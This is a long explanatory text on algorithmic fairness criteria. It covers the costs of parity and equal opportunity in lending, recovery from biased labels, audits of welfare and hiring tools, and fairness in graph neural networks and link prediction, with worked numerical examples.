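Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 1,000 models on each of five prediction tasks from American census surveys, using ordinary algorithms and several methods that change the data or the training. They suspected that earlier comparisons had been unfair, since a method can look better simply because its underlying model is better. To correct for this, they chose new group thresholds for every model to maximize its accuracy, ignoring fairness. They then adjusted the most accurate resulting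 model for equalized odds at various tolerances.

That one adjusted model matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness. Cruz and Hardt suggest that modern algorithms produce scores close enough to the true probabilities on this kind of data for Hardt's theorem to apply. They did not test images or text, and they could include only methods with usable software. Still, for ordinary tables of data, anyone proposing a more complicated method now needs to show that it does better. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on such tools, lists Cruz and Hardt's software as compatible with any model that produces scores.

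### Using the sensitive attribute to decide

Group thresholds have the disadvantage that the lender must know each applicant's group and use it openly.

| Method | Criteria it can serve | Group needed in training | Group needed for each decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling and reweighing | Statistical parity | Yes | No |
| Covariance constraint | Statistical parity, equality of opportunity | Yes | No |
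| Prices for approvals | Statistical parity, equality of opportunity, equalized odds | Yes | No |
| Adversarial training | Statistical parity, equality of opportunity, equalized odds | Yes | No, but the predictor often uses it |
| Group thresholds | Statistical parity, equality of opportunity, equalized odds | Yes, to set the thresholds | Yes |

Zafar and colleagues point out that using the protected attribute to avoid disparate impact can itself be disparate treatment. In American hiring, the 1991 ban on separate cut-offs rules out setting different thresholds by race or sex, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex in any part of a credit transaction. In Europe, a 2011 ruling of the Court of Justice barred insurers from charging women less than men, even though, as Kamiran and Calders note, men have more accidents.

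Methods that use the attribute only in training avoid this open difference in treatment, but they may reproduce part of it through other features. With the charge of 0.2, a classifier that takes the group as an input would approve people in group A above a repayment probability of 60% and people in group B above 40%. If it takes postcodes as an input instead, the average charge in a postcode where 90% of applicants belong to group A is 0.16. The best threshold there is 58%, compared with 42% in a postcode where 90% belong to group B.

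A member of group B who lives among members of group A then needs a probability of 58% instead of 40%. Hiding the attribute has made the correction less precise, so it misses some members of the group it was meant to help. Hiding the attribute may not settle the legal question either. The Australian Sex Discrimination Act, as Kamiran and Calders quote it, also covers less favourable treatment because of "a characteristic that appertains generally to persons of the sex", so someone who loses out because of a proxy might have a complaint.

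### Learning without the sensitive attribute

Sometimes the developer does not have the attribute even for training, because the law discourages collecting it or people decline to give it. Agarwal and colleagues called this an open problem in 2018. According to *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026), a paper on statistical parity for numerical predictions, methods for models that cannot use the attribute often rely on noisy proxies or robust optimisation.

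A noisy proxy is a guess at each person's group, for example from a name or an address. Suppose the lender that selects 45% of group A and 24% of group B has a proxy that is right for 80% of each group. The selection rate is 40.8% (0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 24%) for people the proxy labels as group A and 28.2% for those it labels as group B. The gap appears to be 12.6 points instead of 21. A lender that knows how often the proxy is wrong can divide the apparent gap by 0.6 (0.8 − 0.2) to recover the true gap.

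This correction works only if the proxy's mistakes are unrelated to the decisions, and they may well be related. For example, if the proxy is an address, it misclassifies the members of group B who live among members of group A, and these people may be richer than the rest of group B.

Robust optimisation makes less precise assumptions. The developer specifies a range of groupings consistent with the available information, and trains the model to keep the gap small even in the grouping where it is largest. This protects against errors in the proxy, but a wide range can make the model correct for gaps that do not exist.

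Noise in the group labels is easier to handle when it is added deliberately. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) studies the case where people disclose their group in a form that protects their privacy. In a simple version, each person reports the truth with a known probability and otherwise gives a false answer, so no single report reveals much. Because the errors are random and the developer knows their rate, it can estimate the true rates for each group and adjust the classifier to satisfy equalized odds. This protection requires more data. If 80% of reports are true and the groups are equally large, the developer needs nearly three times as many people to measure a gap as precisely as it could with everyone's real group.

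## What meeting a criterion costs, and whom it helps

Hardt and colleagues tried their criteria on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, and their results framed the later debate about cost. The scores were on a scale from 300 to 850 and covered Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people. They imagined a lender that breaks even on people with an 82% chance of not defaulting, which means a bad loan costs about 4.6 times what a good loan earns (82/18). They then calculated the lender's most profitable score thresholds under each of five rules.

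| Rule | Thresholds | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | One per race, at the score where 82% of that race repay | 100% |
| Race-blind | One for everybody, at the score where 82% repay overall | 99.3% |
| Equality of opportunity | One per race, so that the same share of repayers qualify | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Two per race, with a lottery for people who score between them | 80.2% |
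| Statistical parity | One per race, so that the same share of everybody qualifies | 69.8% |

Meeting equality of opportunity cost the lender 7.2% of its maximum profit, less than a quarter of what statistical parity cost. Equalized odds cost more than twice as much as equality of opportunity, because the scores predicted default best for white people and the lender had to give up that extra accuracy.

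Under the two most profitable rules, Black people who would have repaid found it much harder to qualify for a loan than other repayers did. Under statistical parity, they found it easier than other repayers did. Equalized odds made the lender more cautious, so repayers of every race found it slightly harder to get a loan.

These percentages depend on the assumed costs. The 82% figure comes from a score of 620, a common cut-off for prime loans, at which 18% of people defaulted on at least one of their accounts. The chance of default on a particular new loan was only about 2%. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader measure because a higher default rate makes the differences between the criteria easier to see, so the 69.8% is not an estimate of what a real bank would have earned under statistical parity.

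The share of profit a lender keeps under equality of opportunity depends on how much a bad loan costs relative to what a good loan earns. The earlier lender had to choose one true positive rate for both groups (50%, 65%, 80% or 90%). With the same people and scores, it keeps 96% of its maximum profit if a bad loan costs as much as a good loan earns, 89% if it costs twice as much, and 95% if it costs four times as much.

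### A lower limit on errors

Some of the cost of statistical parity does not depend on prices or on the quality of the model. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that under statistical parity

error rate in group A + error rate in group B ≥ gap in base rates

To prove this, start with a classifier that makes no mistakes, so that each group's selection rate equals its base rate. Each mistake adds or removes one approval, so a group's selection rate can't differ from its base rate by more than its error rate. Under parity, both groups have the same selection rate, s. In the example with 2,000 applicants, the error rate is therefore at least |0.5 − s| in group A and at least |s − 0.2| in group B. The two error rates add up to at least 0.3 for any s.

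The lender's existing model, which does not satisfy parity, has error rates of 15% and 12%. Their total, 27%, is below the 30% minimum for classifiers that satisfy parity, so none of those can match it, however good their data. If the lender's model approved 450 people in group B, as in the earlier combination of parity with equality of opportunity, its error rate there would rise to 33% and the total to 48%.

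At least one group must have an error rate of 15% or more, but the theorem does not determine which. It also counts the two groups equally, whatever their sizes. If group B made up only 5% of the applicants, a lender could make no errors in group A and be wrong about 30% of group B, and its overall error rate would be 1.5%. A developer who reported only the overall accuracy might conclude that parity barely reduced accuracy.

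Partial parity lowers the limit. By the same argument, if selection rates may differ by up to 10 points, the error rates must add up to at least 20%. Equality of opportunity imposes no such limit, because a perfect predictor satisfies it.

### When a constraint makes a model more accurate

Zhao and Gordon's theorem defines errors relative to the recorded outcomes. If those records are biased, a constraint that seems to reduce accuracy may increase it. Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that training a classifier to satisfy equality of opportunity can sometimes recover the most accurate classifier from biased data.

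Suppose a company has records on 2,000 men and 1,000 women, and half of each group are good workers. Half of each group did well on an aptitude test. Of those, 80% are good workers, compared with 20% of the people who did badly. The managers labelled the men correctly, but they labelled a random half of the women who are good workers as poor workers.

| Women's test result | Good workers | Labelled good | Labelled poor |
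|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (500 women) | 400 | 200 | 300 |
| Weak (500 women) | 100 | 50 | 450 |

Most of the women with strong results now have a "poor" label. The rule that fits the records best therefore selects men with strong results and no women. Judged by the records, it makes 650 mistakes, but it actually makes 900, including 500 rejections of good women.

The company then requires equal true positive rates, calculated from the same faulty labels. The rule that rejects all women now fails, because its rates are 80% for men and 0% for women. Selecting everybody with a strong result gives 80% for both (800 of 1,000 men and 200 of 250 women). This rule makes 750 mistakes according to the records but only 600 in reality. Rejecting everyone would also satisfy the criterion, but it would make 1,250 mistakes according to the records. Most of those would be about men, so the accurate data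 on men keep the model from rejecting all women.

The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- The groups truly have equal base rates, and the best classifier selects the same share of each group and has the same error rate in each.
- The best classifier's errors are random.
- The data on group A are accurate.
- Whether a record from group B is missing or mislabelled may depend on the person's true outcome, but not on their features.
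- There are enough data to ignore sampling error.

Two inequalities must also hold. Let r be group B's share of the population, η the best classifier's error rate, and ν the share of group B's positive cases that are mislabelled. Let β₁ and β₀ be the shares of group B's positive and negative cases that remain in the data. Then

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₁(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₀] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₀ − ηβ₁(1 − 2ν)] > 0

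If the first inequality fails, rejecting everyone fits the data better than the correct rule does, and if the second fails, accepting everyone does. In the example, the left sides are 0.33 and 0.67. Both inequalities hold for any amount of this kind of bias if group B is at most a third of the population and the best classifier is wrong less than a quarter of the time.

Other remedies work less often. Equalized odds would exclude the correct rule in the example, because its false positive rate according to the records is 20% for men and 40% for women. Statistical parity fails when good women are missing from the records. If the test were perfect and half of the good women's records were missing, the correct rule would select half of the men but only a third of the remaining women. Parity would work for the mislabelling in the example, because a wrong label does not change how many women did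 well on the test, although Blum and Stangl call parity inadequate for mislabelling too.

Reweighing can correct missing records or wrong labels separately, but it can miss a combination of the two. Suppose 25% of the men and 25% of the women (100 of 400) are good workers. The records omit 200 of the 300 women who are not good workers, and mislabel 50 of the 100 who are. Of the 200 women still in the records, 50 are labeled "good". That is 25%, the same as for men, so reweighing changes nothing.

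*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to arbitrary data distributions, provided that the most accurate classifier is fair and is robust in a technical sense. The assumption that bias ignores people's features is harder to accept. In the earlier promotion example, managers marked down 200 good women who worked part-time. A model that promotes exactly the people with good reviews makes no mistakes according to the records, so its recorded true positive rate is 100% for both sexes. It therefore satisfies equality of opportunity while denying promotion to all 200 women.

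### Equal base rates that hide a disparity

Researchers rarely know which labels are wrong. Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, partly avoided this problem by using data from an experiment on age discrimination. The experimenters had sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities, with ages assigned so that older and younger applicants were comparably qualified. Employers called back 19% of the younger applicants and 14% of the middle-aged and older ones. This difference is therefore evidence of discrimination.

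Sariola and colleagues trained models to imitate the employers' decisions. To make the training data look fair, they randomly deleted older applicants who had received no callback, until the callback rates were equal. Each model then selected the 16% of test applicants with the highest scores. The researchers compared false positive rates, first with the employers' original decisions as the test labels and then with repaired labels.

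For the repair, they estimated how much being younger would raise each applicant's chance of a callback. They removed callbacks from the younger applicants who seemed to have gained most from their age and gave callbacks to older applicants until the rates matched. The table gives the younger group's false positive rate minus the older group's, so a positive number means the model favours the young.

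| Training data | Test labels | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.8 points |
| Equal callback rates | Original | −3.1 points |
| Equal callback rates | Repaired | 4.2 points |
| Repaired | Repaired | 1.7 points |

Equalizing the callback rates seemed to have overcorrected the model in favour of older applicants when it was measured against the employers' own decisions, but the model still favoured younger applicants when measured against the repaired labels. A neural network trained on data with equal callback rates had a disparity of 9.5 points on the repaired labels, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of about 10%. Repairing the training labels as well reduced the random forest's disparity by 60% and slightly lowered its accuracy.

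The reversal is a good reason to distrust false positive rates based on biased labels. The size of the remaining disparity is less certain, because it depends on which labels the repair changed, and nobody knows which callbacks employers would have made without discriminating. The models also predicted callbacks poorly. Comparing selection rates would have needed no repair, because the experiment made the age groups comparable, as most real applicants are not. Statistical parity is therefore a natural test of discrimination for résumés like these.

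### What happens to the borrowers

Profit and accuracy describe a criterion's cost to the lender. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what happens to the people who get the extra loans. In their model, a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after a default. Their simulation assumes a gain of 75 points and a loss of 150. For someone who repays with probability ρ, the expected change is

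75ρ − 150(1 − ρ)

A loan raises the borrower's score on average if ρ, the probability of repayment, is above two-thirds. A lender that loses four times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one needs ρ above 80% to make money on average. Loans with ρ between two-thirds and 80% are therefore expected to lose the lender money but raise the borrower's score. Below two-thirds, a loan is expected to lose the lender money and lower the borrower's score.

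As a lender approves more of a group, starting with its safest members, the group's average credit score first rises and then falls. Liu and colleagues call it active harm if the average ends up lower than before anyone borrowed, and relative harm if it ends up lower than it would under a lender that only maximized profit. In their model, a profit-maximizing lender never causes active harm, provided that a loan needs a higher probability of repayment to be profitable than to raise the borrower's expected score.

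Applying these numbers to the 1,000 people in group B shows how parity can hurt them.

| Lending in group B | Repaid | Defaulted | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 160 | 80 | 0 |
| Statistical parity, reaching the same repayers | 160 | 290 | −31.5 points |
| Statistical parity, reaching every repayer | 200 | 250 | −22.5 points |
| Perfect prediction, without parity | 200 | 0 | +15 points |

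A lender that had to make 450 loans in group B would lower the group's average score even if it found every repayer there. The existing model satisfies equalized odds, but it raises group A's average score by 22.5 points and leaves group B's unchanged, so the groups grow further apart.

Liu and colleagues ran their simulation on the same 2003 credit data, using only the Black and white groups. When a bad loan cost four times what a good one earned, statistical parity lowered the average score of Black people. When a bad loan cost ten times what a good one earned, parity did not lower it, because the bank was stricter with everyone and needed fewer Black approvals to match the white approval rate. Equality of opportunity did not lower the average in either case, and at the lower cost its effect was similar to that of maximizing profit.

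A bank that must use one selection rate for both groups will choose a rate that suits the larger group, which brings in most of the bank's profit. The smaller the disadvantaged group, the further its selection rate can move from the level that would help it most.

Liu and colleagues found theoretical cases where equality of opportunity causes active harm and statistical parity does not. Equality of opportunity can also make a bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no constraint. This can happen if the group has a lower selection rate but a higher true positive rate, perhaps because the group is very unequal and most of its repayers have excellent scores. The bank may then lower that true positive rate to match the other group's.

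The simulation assumes that a refusal has no effect. This is reasonable for credit scores, which fall much further after a default than after an unsuccessful application, but a person refused a loan may also lose the chance to buy a house or start a business. The simulation also assumes that the bank estimates risk correctly. If the bank underestimates how many people in the disadvantaged group would repay, it lends that group too little to begin with, and both criteria become more likely to help.

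Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender with a good model of these effects could use it to maximize the disadvantaged group's average improvement while limiting the lender's loss of profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) develops a training method with limits on delayed harm, and developers can combine these limits with criteria such as statistical parity. Both approaches require data on what happened to people after earlier decisions, which many organisations do not collect.

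### Group thresholds on eight data sets

The theory does not show how well the standard methods work on ordinary data. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) ran eight evaluations of Fairlearn's tool for setting group thresholds, in fields including criminal justice, income, lending, healthcare and education. Two evaluations used the same law school data, leaving seven independent sources. Narla trained up to three standard models on each and compared the statistical parity gap before and after applying the tool.

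The tool reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 20 points. It increased the gap in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been below 5 points. The table gives some of the results, in percentage points.

| Data and model | Gap before | Gap after | Gap after, with better measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam results, gradient boosting | 35.1 | 3.0 | |
| Income, gradient boosting | 30.2 | 37.3 | 7.8 |
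| School mathematics, random forest | 23.5 | 36.3 | 0.7 |
| Farm loans, gradient boosting | 0.9 | 3.1 | |

Most of the failures with large initial gaps came from how the gap was measured. With more than two groups, Narla defined the gap as the highest selection rate minus the lowest, so a tiny group could determine the result. The COMPAS test data, for example, contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. Excluding groups with fewer than 30 people raised successes from 9 to 13 out of 14. The remaining failure was the random forest for school mathematics. It had nearly memorised its training data, so thresholds chosen on those data did not suit new students. Choosing the thresholds on separate data reduced the gap to 0.7 points.

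The harm in the nearly equal cases was small. The three gaps grew by 0.1, 1.1 and 2.2 points, and the four cases came from only two sources. This is weak evidence that adjustment generally backfires when a gap is small, but it does suggest measuring the gap before adjusting.

The results for Lending Club, an online lender, raise a more serious concern. Before the adjustment, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Afterwards the ratio was 0.97. But the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4% overall, although only 20% had defaulted. If a lender refused everyone predicted to default, it would refuse poor applicants about as often as rich ones, but far more often than before the adjustment.

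The fairness constraint may not have caused most of that increase. The original models used the usual threshold of 50%, while the adjustment tool maximized balanced accuracy, which gives people who default as much total weight as the much larger number who repay. Narla did not test that objective without the constraint. The reported losses of accuracy are also hard to attribute to the constraint. On the law school data, they ranged from 1 point for a random forest to 16 points for gradient boosting, although both models ended up with almost equal selection rates.

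### Amsterdam's welfare model

A system can also look acceptable in testing but fail in use. Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications its staff should investigate. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, it used 15 data points and learned from historical data, and an employee checked the applications it selected. The city also analysed it for bias by characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality.

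Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated Amsterdam's project in 2025. Amsterdam had taken fairness unusually seriously. By contrast, Lighthouse Reports had previously learned that Rotterdam never ran code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and that the French social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam gave the reporters several versions of its model and data on how it had assessed real applicants.

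When early tests showed bias, the city revised the model and piloted it on live applications. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city abandoned the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The Pulitzer Center reports that the city found the model neither fair nor effective. A commentary, The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, says that the revision involved reweighting the training data, and that the model unfairly targeted migrants and men at first, and Dutch nationals and women later.

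If that account is right, the bias changed direction but did not go away. The correction may have been too strong, or the new applicants may have differed from those in the historical data. A test on historical data cannot detect such a difference, but the pilot could. Because the city ran the pilot before adopting the model, it learned of the failure early enough to stop.

### Language models and hiring tools

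An employer can use a general-purpose language model as a classifier by giving it a résumé and a job description and asking for a rating. Auditors often test such a model the way researchers test employers, by changing only the name or pronouns on an application. This test does not require knowing who would have done the job well.

A model can pass a fairness test because it is bad at the task. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of AI résumé screening, calls this the "illusion of neutrality". A model that ignores the résumés and selects applicants at random treats every name alike and satisfies statistical parity and equalized odds, but it is useless to the employer and to qualified applicants. An auditor therefore also has to check whether the model prefers qualified applicants to unqualified ones.

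Combining different jobs in one audit can also hide a disparity. HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* describes a 2026 Stanford study of 4 million job applications, which found that a hiring tool could pass an overall audit while systematically screening out Black and Asian candidates for particular roles. Rates for different jobs can cancel out in the total, as the rates for men and women within each race did in the earlier lending example.

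*Applied and Filtered* (2026) found a related problem at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency that uses a commercial platform called TalentClue to search for and shortlist candidates. The audit followed candidates through seven stages, including automated processing, decisions by the agency's staff and decisions by employers. Overall outcomes for men and women were statistically indistinguishable, which hid substantial disparities within the process. The agency could not fully check TalentClue because it lacked key information about how the software matched candidates to jobs and how the vendor had evaluated it.

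## Applying the criteria to predictions on graphs

Every classifier described so far uses only a person's own features. A lender may also have records of who sends money to whom, and a social network has records of who is friends with whom. If friends tend to have similar finances, a model can predict repayment better by also using data about the applicant's friends. But friends also tend to share a race, religion or age, a tendency called homophily, so the same data can reveal the applicant's group.

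### Graphs and graph neural networks

A graph is a set of nodes joined by links. Graphs can describe systems such as social, academic and biological networks (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2025, *Graph Learning*). Here the nodes are usually people and the links are friendships or transactions. Nodes joined by a link are neighbours, and a node's degree is the number of links it has.

Two prediction tasks on graphs matter for fairness. Node classification predicts a property of a node, such as whether a person will repay a loan, often when that property is known for only some of the nodes. Link prediction estimates whether two nodes are linked or will be, and a social network can use it to suggest friends.

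The standard tool for both tasks is a graph neural network. In each layer, it updates its description of every node v by combining it with the descriptions of v's neighbours, u:

new h(v) = σ( W h(v) + Σ W h(u) / c(u, v) )

Here h(v) is a list of numbers that describes node v and starts out as v's features. The learning algorithm sets the weights, W. The number c(u, v) controls how much each neighbour counts, and σ is a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A common version averages the node and its neighbours with equal weight, so if a person has four friends, each friend counts for a fifth. After two layers, a person's description also reflects friends of friends. A last step turns the descriptions into predictions.

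Two applicants with identical finances can get different decisions because one of them has friends who defaulted. Using the friends' defaults may improve the predictions, but it also judges people unusually directly by what others did.

### The criteria for nodes

For node classification, graph papers use the statistical parity gap and the equal opportunity gap in their ordinary form. For example, *BeMap* (Lin, Kang and colleagues, 2023) uses ΔSP for the difference between two groups' selection rates and ΔEO for the difference between their true positive rates. *Equipping Federated Graph Neural Networks with Structure-Aware Group Fairness* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same two differences but calls the second criterion equalized odds, although it doesn't compare false positive rates.

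For more than two groups, *FairProp* (Kariotakis and Konar, 2026) computes the statistical parity gap by subtracting the lowest selection rate from the highest, as Fairlearn does. The equal opportunity gap extends in the same way, using true positive rates.

A model may also sort people into several classes, for example by field of work. The total variation distance that Dwork and colleagues used then measures the departure from statistical parity. For equality of opportunity, one can compare how often the model correctly identifies members of each class in different groups. Kariotakis and Konar instead use the distance between the groups' average scores for all the classes. This measure is smoother but can miss differences in the final decisions.

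The links affect these measures only through the model's predictions, so deleting every link after the model has made them would leave both gaps unchanged. *Estimating Fair Graphs from Graph-Stationary Data* (2025) notes that past work on graphs has mostly judged fairness node by node in this way.

### How averaging can reveal a person's group

Suppose a feature averages 1 in group A and 0 in group B, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The feature's values overlap a lot between the groups, so the best guess at a person's group from the feature is right 69% of the time.

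Suppose we replace each person's feature with the average over ten neighbours, eight of them from the person's own group. We leave out the person's own feature to keep the arithmetic simple. The group means become 0.8 in group A and 0.2 in group B, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.6. But averaging ten independent values reduces the standard deviation within each group from 1 to 1/√10, or 0.32. The gap therefore grows from 1 to 1.9 standard deviations, which makes the groups easier to tell apart.

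| What the model sees | Gap between group averages | Spread within groups | Gap in standard deviations | Correct guesses of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own feature | 1 | 1 | 1 | 69% |
| Ten neighbours, 8 from own group | 0.6 | 0.32 | 1.9 | 83% |
| Ten neighbours, 6 from own group | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.6 | 62% |
| Ten neighbours, 5 from own group | 0 | 0.32 | 0 | 50% |
| Ten neighbours, 2 from own group | 0.6, reversed | 0.32 | 1.9 | 83% |

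A lender that approves everyone above 0.5 has a statistical parity gap of 38 percentage points if it uses the feature itself, and 66 if it uses the average over the eight-to-two neighbourhood. A second layer averages these averages. If a person's friends have no friends in common except that person, the gap between the group means falls to 0.36 and the spread within each group to 0.14, and the best guess of a person's group is right 90% of the time.

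The same averaging makes graph neural networks useful when neighbours tend to share an outcome, such as repaying, because it reduces noise and makes repayers easier to recognise. A developer can't keep this benefit and avoid the other effect just by choosing a different number of neighbours.

Lin and colleagues measured the effect on Pokec-z, a sample of users from a Slovak social network. They trained an ordinary neural network, which ignores links, and a graph neural network of the same size to predict a label, without giving either one the sensitive attribute. They froze the first layer of each and trained a simple classifier to predict users' groups from that layer's output. For the ordinary network, the classifier predicted the majority group for everyone. For the graph neural network, it was much more accurate for users whose neighbours mostly belonged to the minority. Since the two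 networks differed only in whether they used the links, the information about groups must have come from the links. This is only one data set, and information about group does not always lead to a gap in decisions between groups.

The theory in the same paper is less convincing. Lin and colleagues prove that an averaging step multiplies the average squared distance between nodes and the centre of their group by the average of 1/degree. If each node has ten neighbours, the average squared distance falls to a tenth, as in the example. But they assume that links form at random, regardless of group. In such a network, every node's neighbours have the same mix of groups on average, so averaging would erase the difference between the groups. Lin and colleagues state that each group's centre stays where it was, but they prove this only for the average over all nodes.

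### When averaging makes groups harder to tell apart

Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Dyadic Fairness*, derive how much the gap between the groups' averages shrinks. Apart from an error that depends on how much people vary within their groups, one averaging step multiplies the gap by

1 − (share of group A's neighbours who are in B + share of group B's neighbours who are in A)

where each share is an average over the group's members. In the example this is 1 − (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.6. If every link joins members of different groups, the factor is −1. The groups then swap features and are as far apart as before, so adding links between groups does not always help.

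The spread also affects whether the groups become easier to tell apart. *FMP* (2022) shows that, contrary to common belief, links do not always increase bias. It proves that averaging strengthens the group signal if the square of the shrinking factor, multiplied by the number of links, exceeds 1. With eight of ten neighbours from the same group, this product is 0.36 × 10 = 3.6. With six of ten, it is 0.04 × 10 = 0.4, and in the example the signal weakens. The threshold for ten neighbours is between six and seven, but for a person with 100 neighbours, 56 from the same group are enough. Mild homophily can therefore make the group of a person with many links easier to identify, even if it makes the groups of people with fewer links harder to identify.

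Cui and colleagues use a simpler measure, the difference between the share of links that stay within a group and the share that cross between groups. Assuming a linear model, they prove that the correlation between group and the model's descriptions of nodes grows with this difference. The measure works well if the groups are about the same size, but it can mislead if they aren't. Suppose 900 people in group A and 100 in group B each have ten friends, chosen without regard to group. Then 82% of links stay within a group, which looks very unbalanced, but only because group A is so large. In both groups, nine-tenths of people's friends are in group A, so averaging over friends removes the difference between the groups entirely.

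The example also gave everyone the same mix of neighbours, which is unrealistic. *On Dyadic Fairness* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), a commentary on the paper by Li and colleagues, reproduces one of that paper's examples, a network of eight people. One step of averaging reduces the gap between the two groups from 20 to 12.3. But the standard deviation within each group rises from 1.4 to 2.9, because some people have friends in both groups and others have friends only in their own.

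Neighbours' features are usually not independent either. Friends may have similar incomes because they work at the same place, whatever their group. If every pair of a person's ten neighbours had a correlation of 0.3 for such reasons, the spread would fall only to 0.61, and the groups would be no easier to tell apart than before. Measuring the effect on the actual network is safer than inferring it from the amount of homophily.

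A developer who wants a small statistical parity gap might try to make the groups' average descriptions equal. Kariotakis and Konar prove that this makes the groups' average predictions equal when the model predicts a number, such as an income, as a weighted sum. For classification, their upper bound on the gap in average scores also depends on the spread within each group, because the model's last step applies a nonlinear function to the scores.

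### Comparing pairs of people

A link belongs to two people, so it is less obvious which groups a link predictor should treat alike. The usual answer is to compare pairs from the same group with pairs from different groups. Li and colleagues call this dyadic fairness, and *All of the Fairness for Edge Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2020) had already defined statistical parity for links along these lines:

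P(predicted link \| same group) = P(predicted link \| different groups)

Equality of opportunity makes the comparison only among pairs that really are linked:

P(predicted link \| same group, linked) = P(predicted link \| different groups, linked)

*Promoting Fairness in Link Prediction with Graph Enhancement* (2024) names statistical parity and equality of opportunity as fairness concepts for links. Li and colleagues also compare scores among unlinked pairs, which corresponds to the false positive condition in equalized odds.

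Researchers often use average scores instead of yes-or-no predictions. Kariotakis and Konar explain that link predictors usually produce a ranking, which has no natural threshold. Averages can be misleading here too. Li and colleagues tested a standard model on a network of students at the University of North Carolina. Its average scores for true links differed by 1.5 points between same-gender and mixed-gender pairs, but its false negative rates differed by 7.6 points at the threshold where the gap was largest.

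The argument for parity is mostly about segregation. Li and colleagues worry that a system that recommends people of the same religion or ethnic group will gradually separate the groups, and that a news app will show people only political views they already agree with. The ICLR Blog Track adds the example of a job advert that spreads along predicted links. If the system predicts links only between men, a woman never sees an advert for software engineers that her friend clicked on.

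But the criterion protects pairs of people, while the harm falls on individuals and depends on what the link would have brought each of them. A post on the ICLR Blog Track points out that members of a marginalised community may want to find each other online, and that recommending hostile strangers to them can do real harm. For a gay teenager in a small town, equal rates for the two kinds of pair could be the wrong aim.

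Statistical parity also allows a predictor to select accurately from one kind of pair and at random from another, just as it does with groups of individuals. For example, a predictor could select 2% of same-group pairs, all of them true friends, and a random 2% of mixed pairs.

### A perfect predictor fails parity

In a homophilous network, a perfect link predictor satisfies equality of opportunity but fails statistical parity. One network that Li and colleagues used covers 3,111 people at the University of Oklahoma and 73,230 friendships. Of all possible same-gender pairs, 1.92% were friends, compared with 1.11% of mixed-gender pairs. A perfect predictor would therefore have a statistical parity gap of 0.8 percentage points.

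The gap looks tiny because almost all pairs of people are strangers, but two people of the same gender were 1.7 times as likely to be friends. In Cora, a network of scientific articles that cite each other, the rates are 0.65% for articles on the same topic and 0.03% for articles on different topics. That is a ratio of about 20, yet the difference, 0.6 points, is smaller than the one for Oklahoma. Judged by differences, the far more divided network seems the fairer one. (The "sensitive attribute" in Cora is the article's topic, so nobody suffers discrimination in either case.)

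The size of the gap also depends on which pairs the researchers test. Scoring millions of pairs takes a lot of computation, so they usually test the true links and a sample of non-links. In *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity*, Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026) sampled non-links so that each type of pair made up the same share of the non-links as of the links. The table shows what a perfect predictor would score on the Oklahoma network under three choices of test pairs.

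| Pairs in the test | Same-gender pairs predicted | Mixed pairs predicted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every possible pair | 1.92% | 1.11% | 0.8 points |
| All links and as many random non-links | 56% | 42% | 14 points |
| All links and as many non-links, with matching gender mix | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The predictions are equally good in every row. A reader needs to know how the researchers chose the non-links to interpret a statistical parity gap for links or compare it with one from another paper. A comparison among true links avoids this problem because it excludes the non-links.

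### What merging pair types hides

With two groups there are three types of pair, and dyadic fairness merges the two same-group types. Suppose a network has 500 men and 500 women, and the system suggests 10% of man–man pairs, 2% of woman–woman pairs and 6% of mixed pairs. There are as many man–man pairs as woman–woman pairs, so their combined rate is 6%, the same as for mixed pairs, and the statistical parity gap is zero.

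Yet the system suggests about 80 contacts to each man (50 men and 30 women) and only 40 to each woman (10 women and 30 men). If the contacts are worth having, this is a statistical disparity between men and women that the measure designed for links does not detect. Mattos, Lina and Silva (2025), in *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier*, describe this as fairness gerrymandering, where gaps are hidden in subgroups. They note that such a gap on a professional network could mean fewer job leads for women.

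Finer measures existed before their critique. *FairDrop* (2021) describes a version that counts each pair twice, once for each person's attribute. In the example, this gives 8% for men and 4% for women, which reveals the disparity. *Drop Edges and Adapt* (2023) sets out several ways to group links, including some for attributes with more than two values. One can also report the rate for every type of pair, but the number of types grows quickly, from three with two groups to 55 with ten.

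### Measures for rankings

Mattos and colleagues also object that the statistical parity gap does not depend on the order of the suggestions, even though people look mainly at the first few. A system could put all the man–man pairs at the top of the list and all the woman–woman pairs at the bottom without changing the gap.

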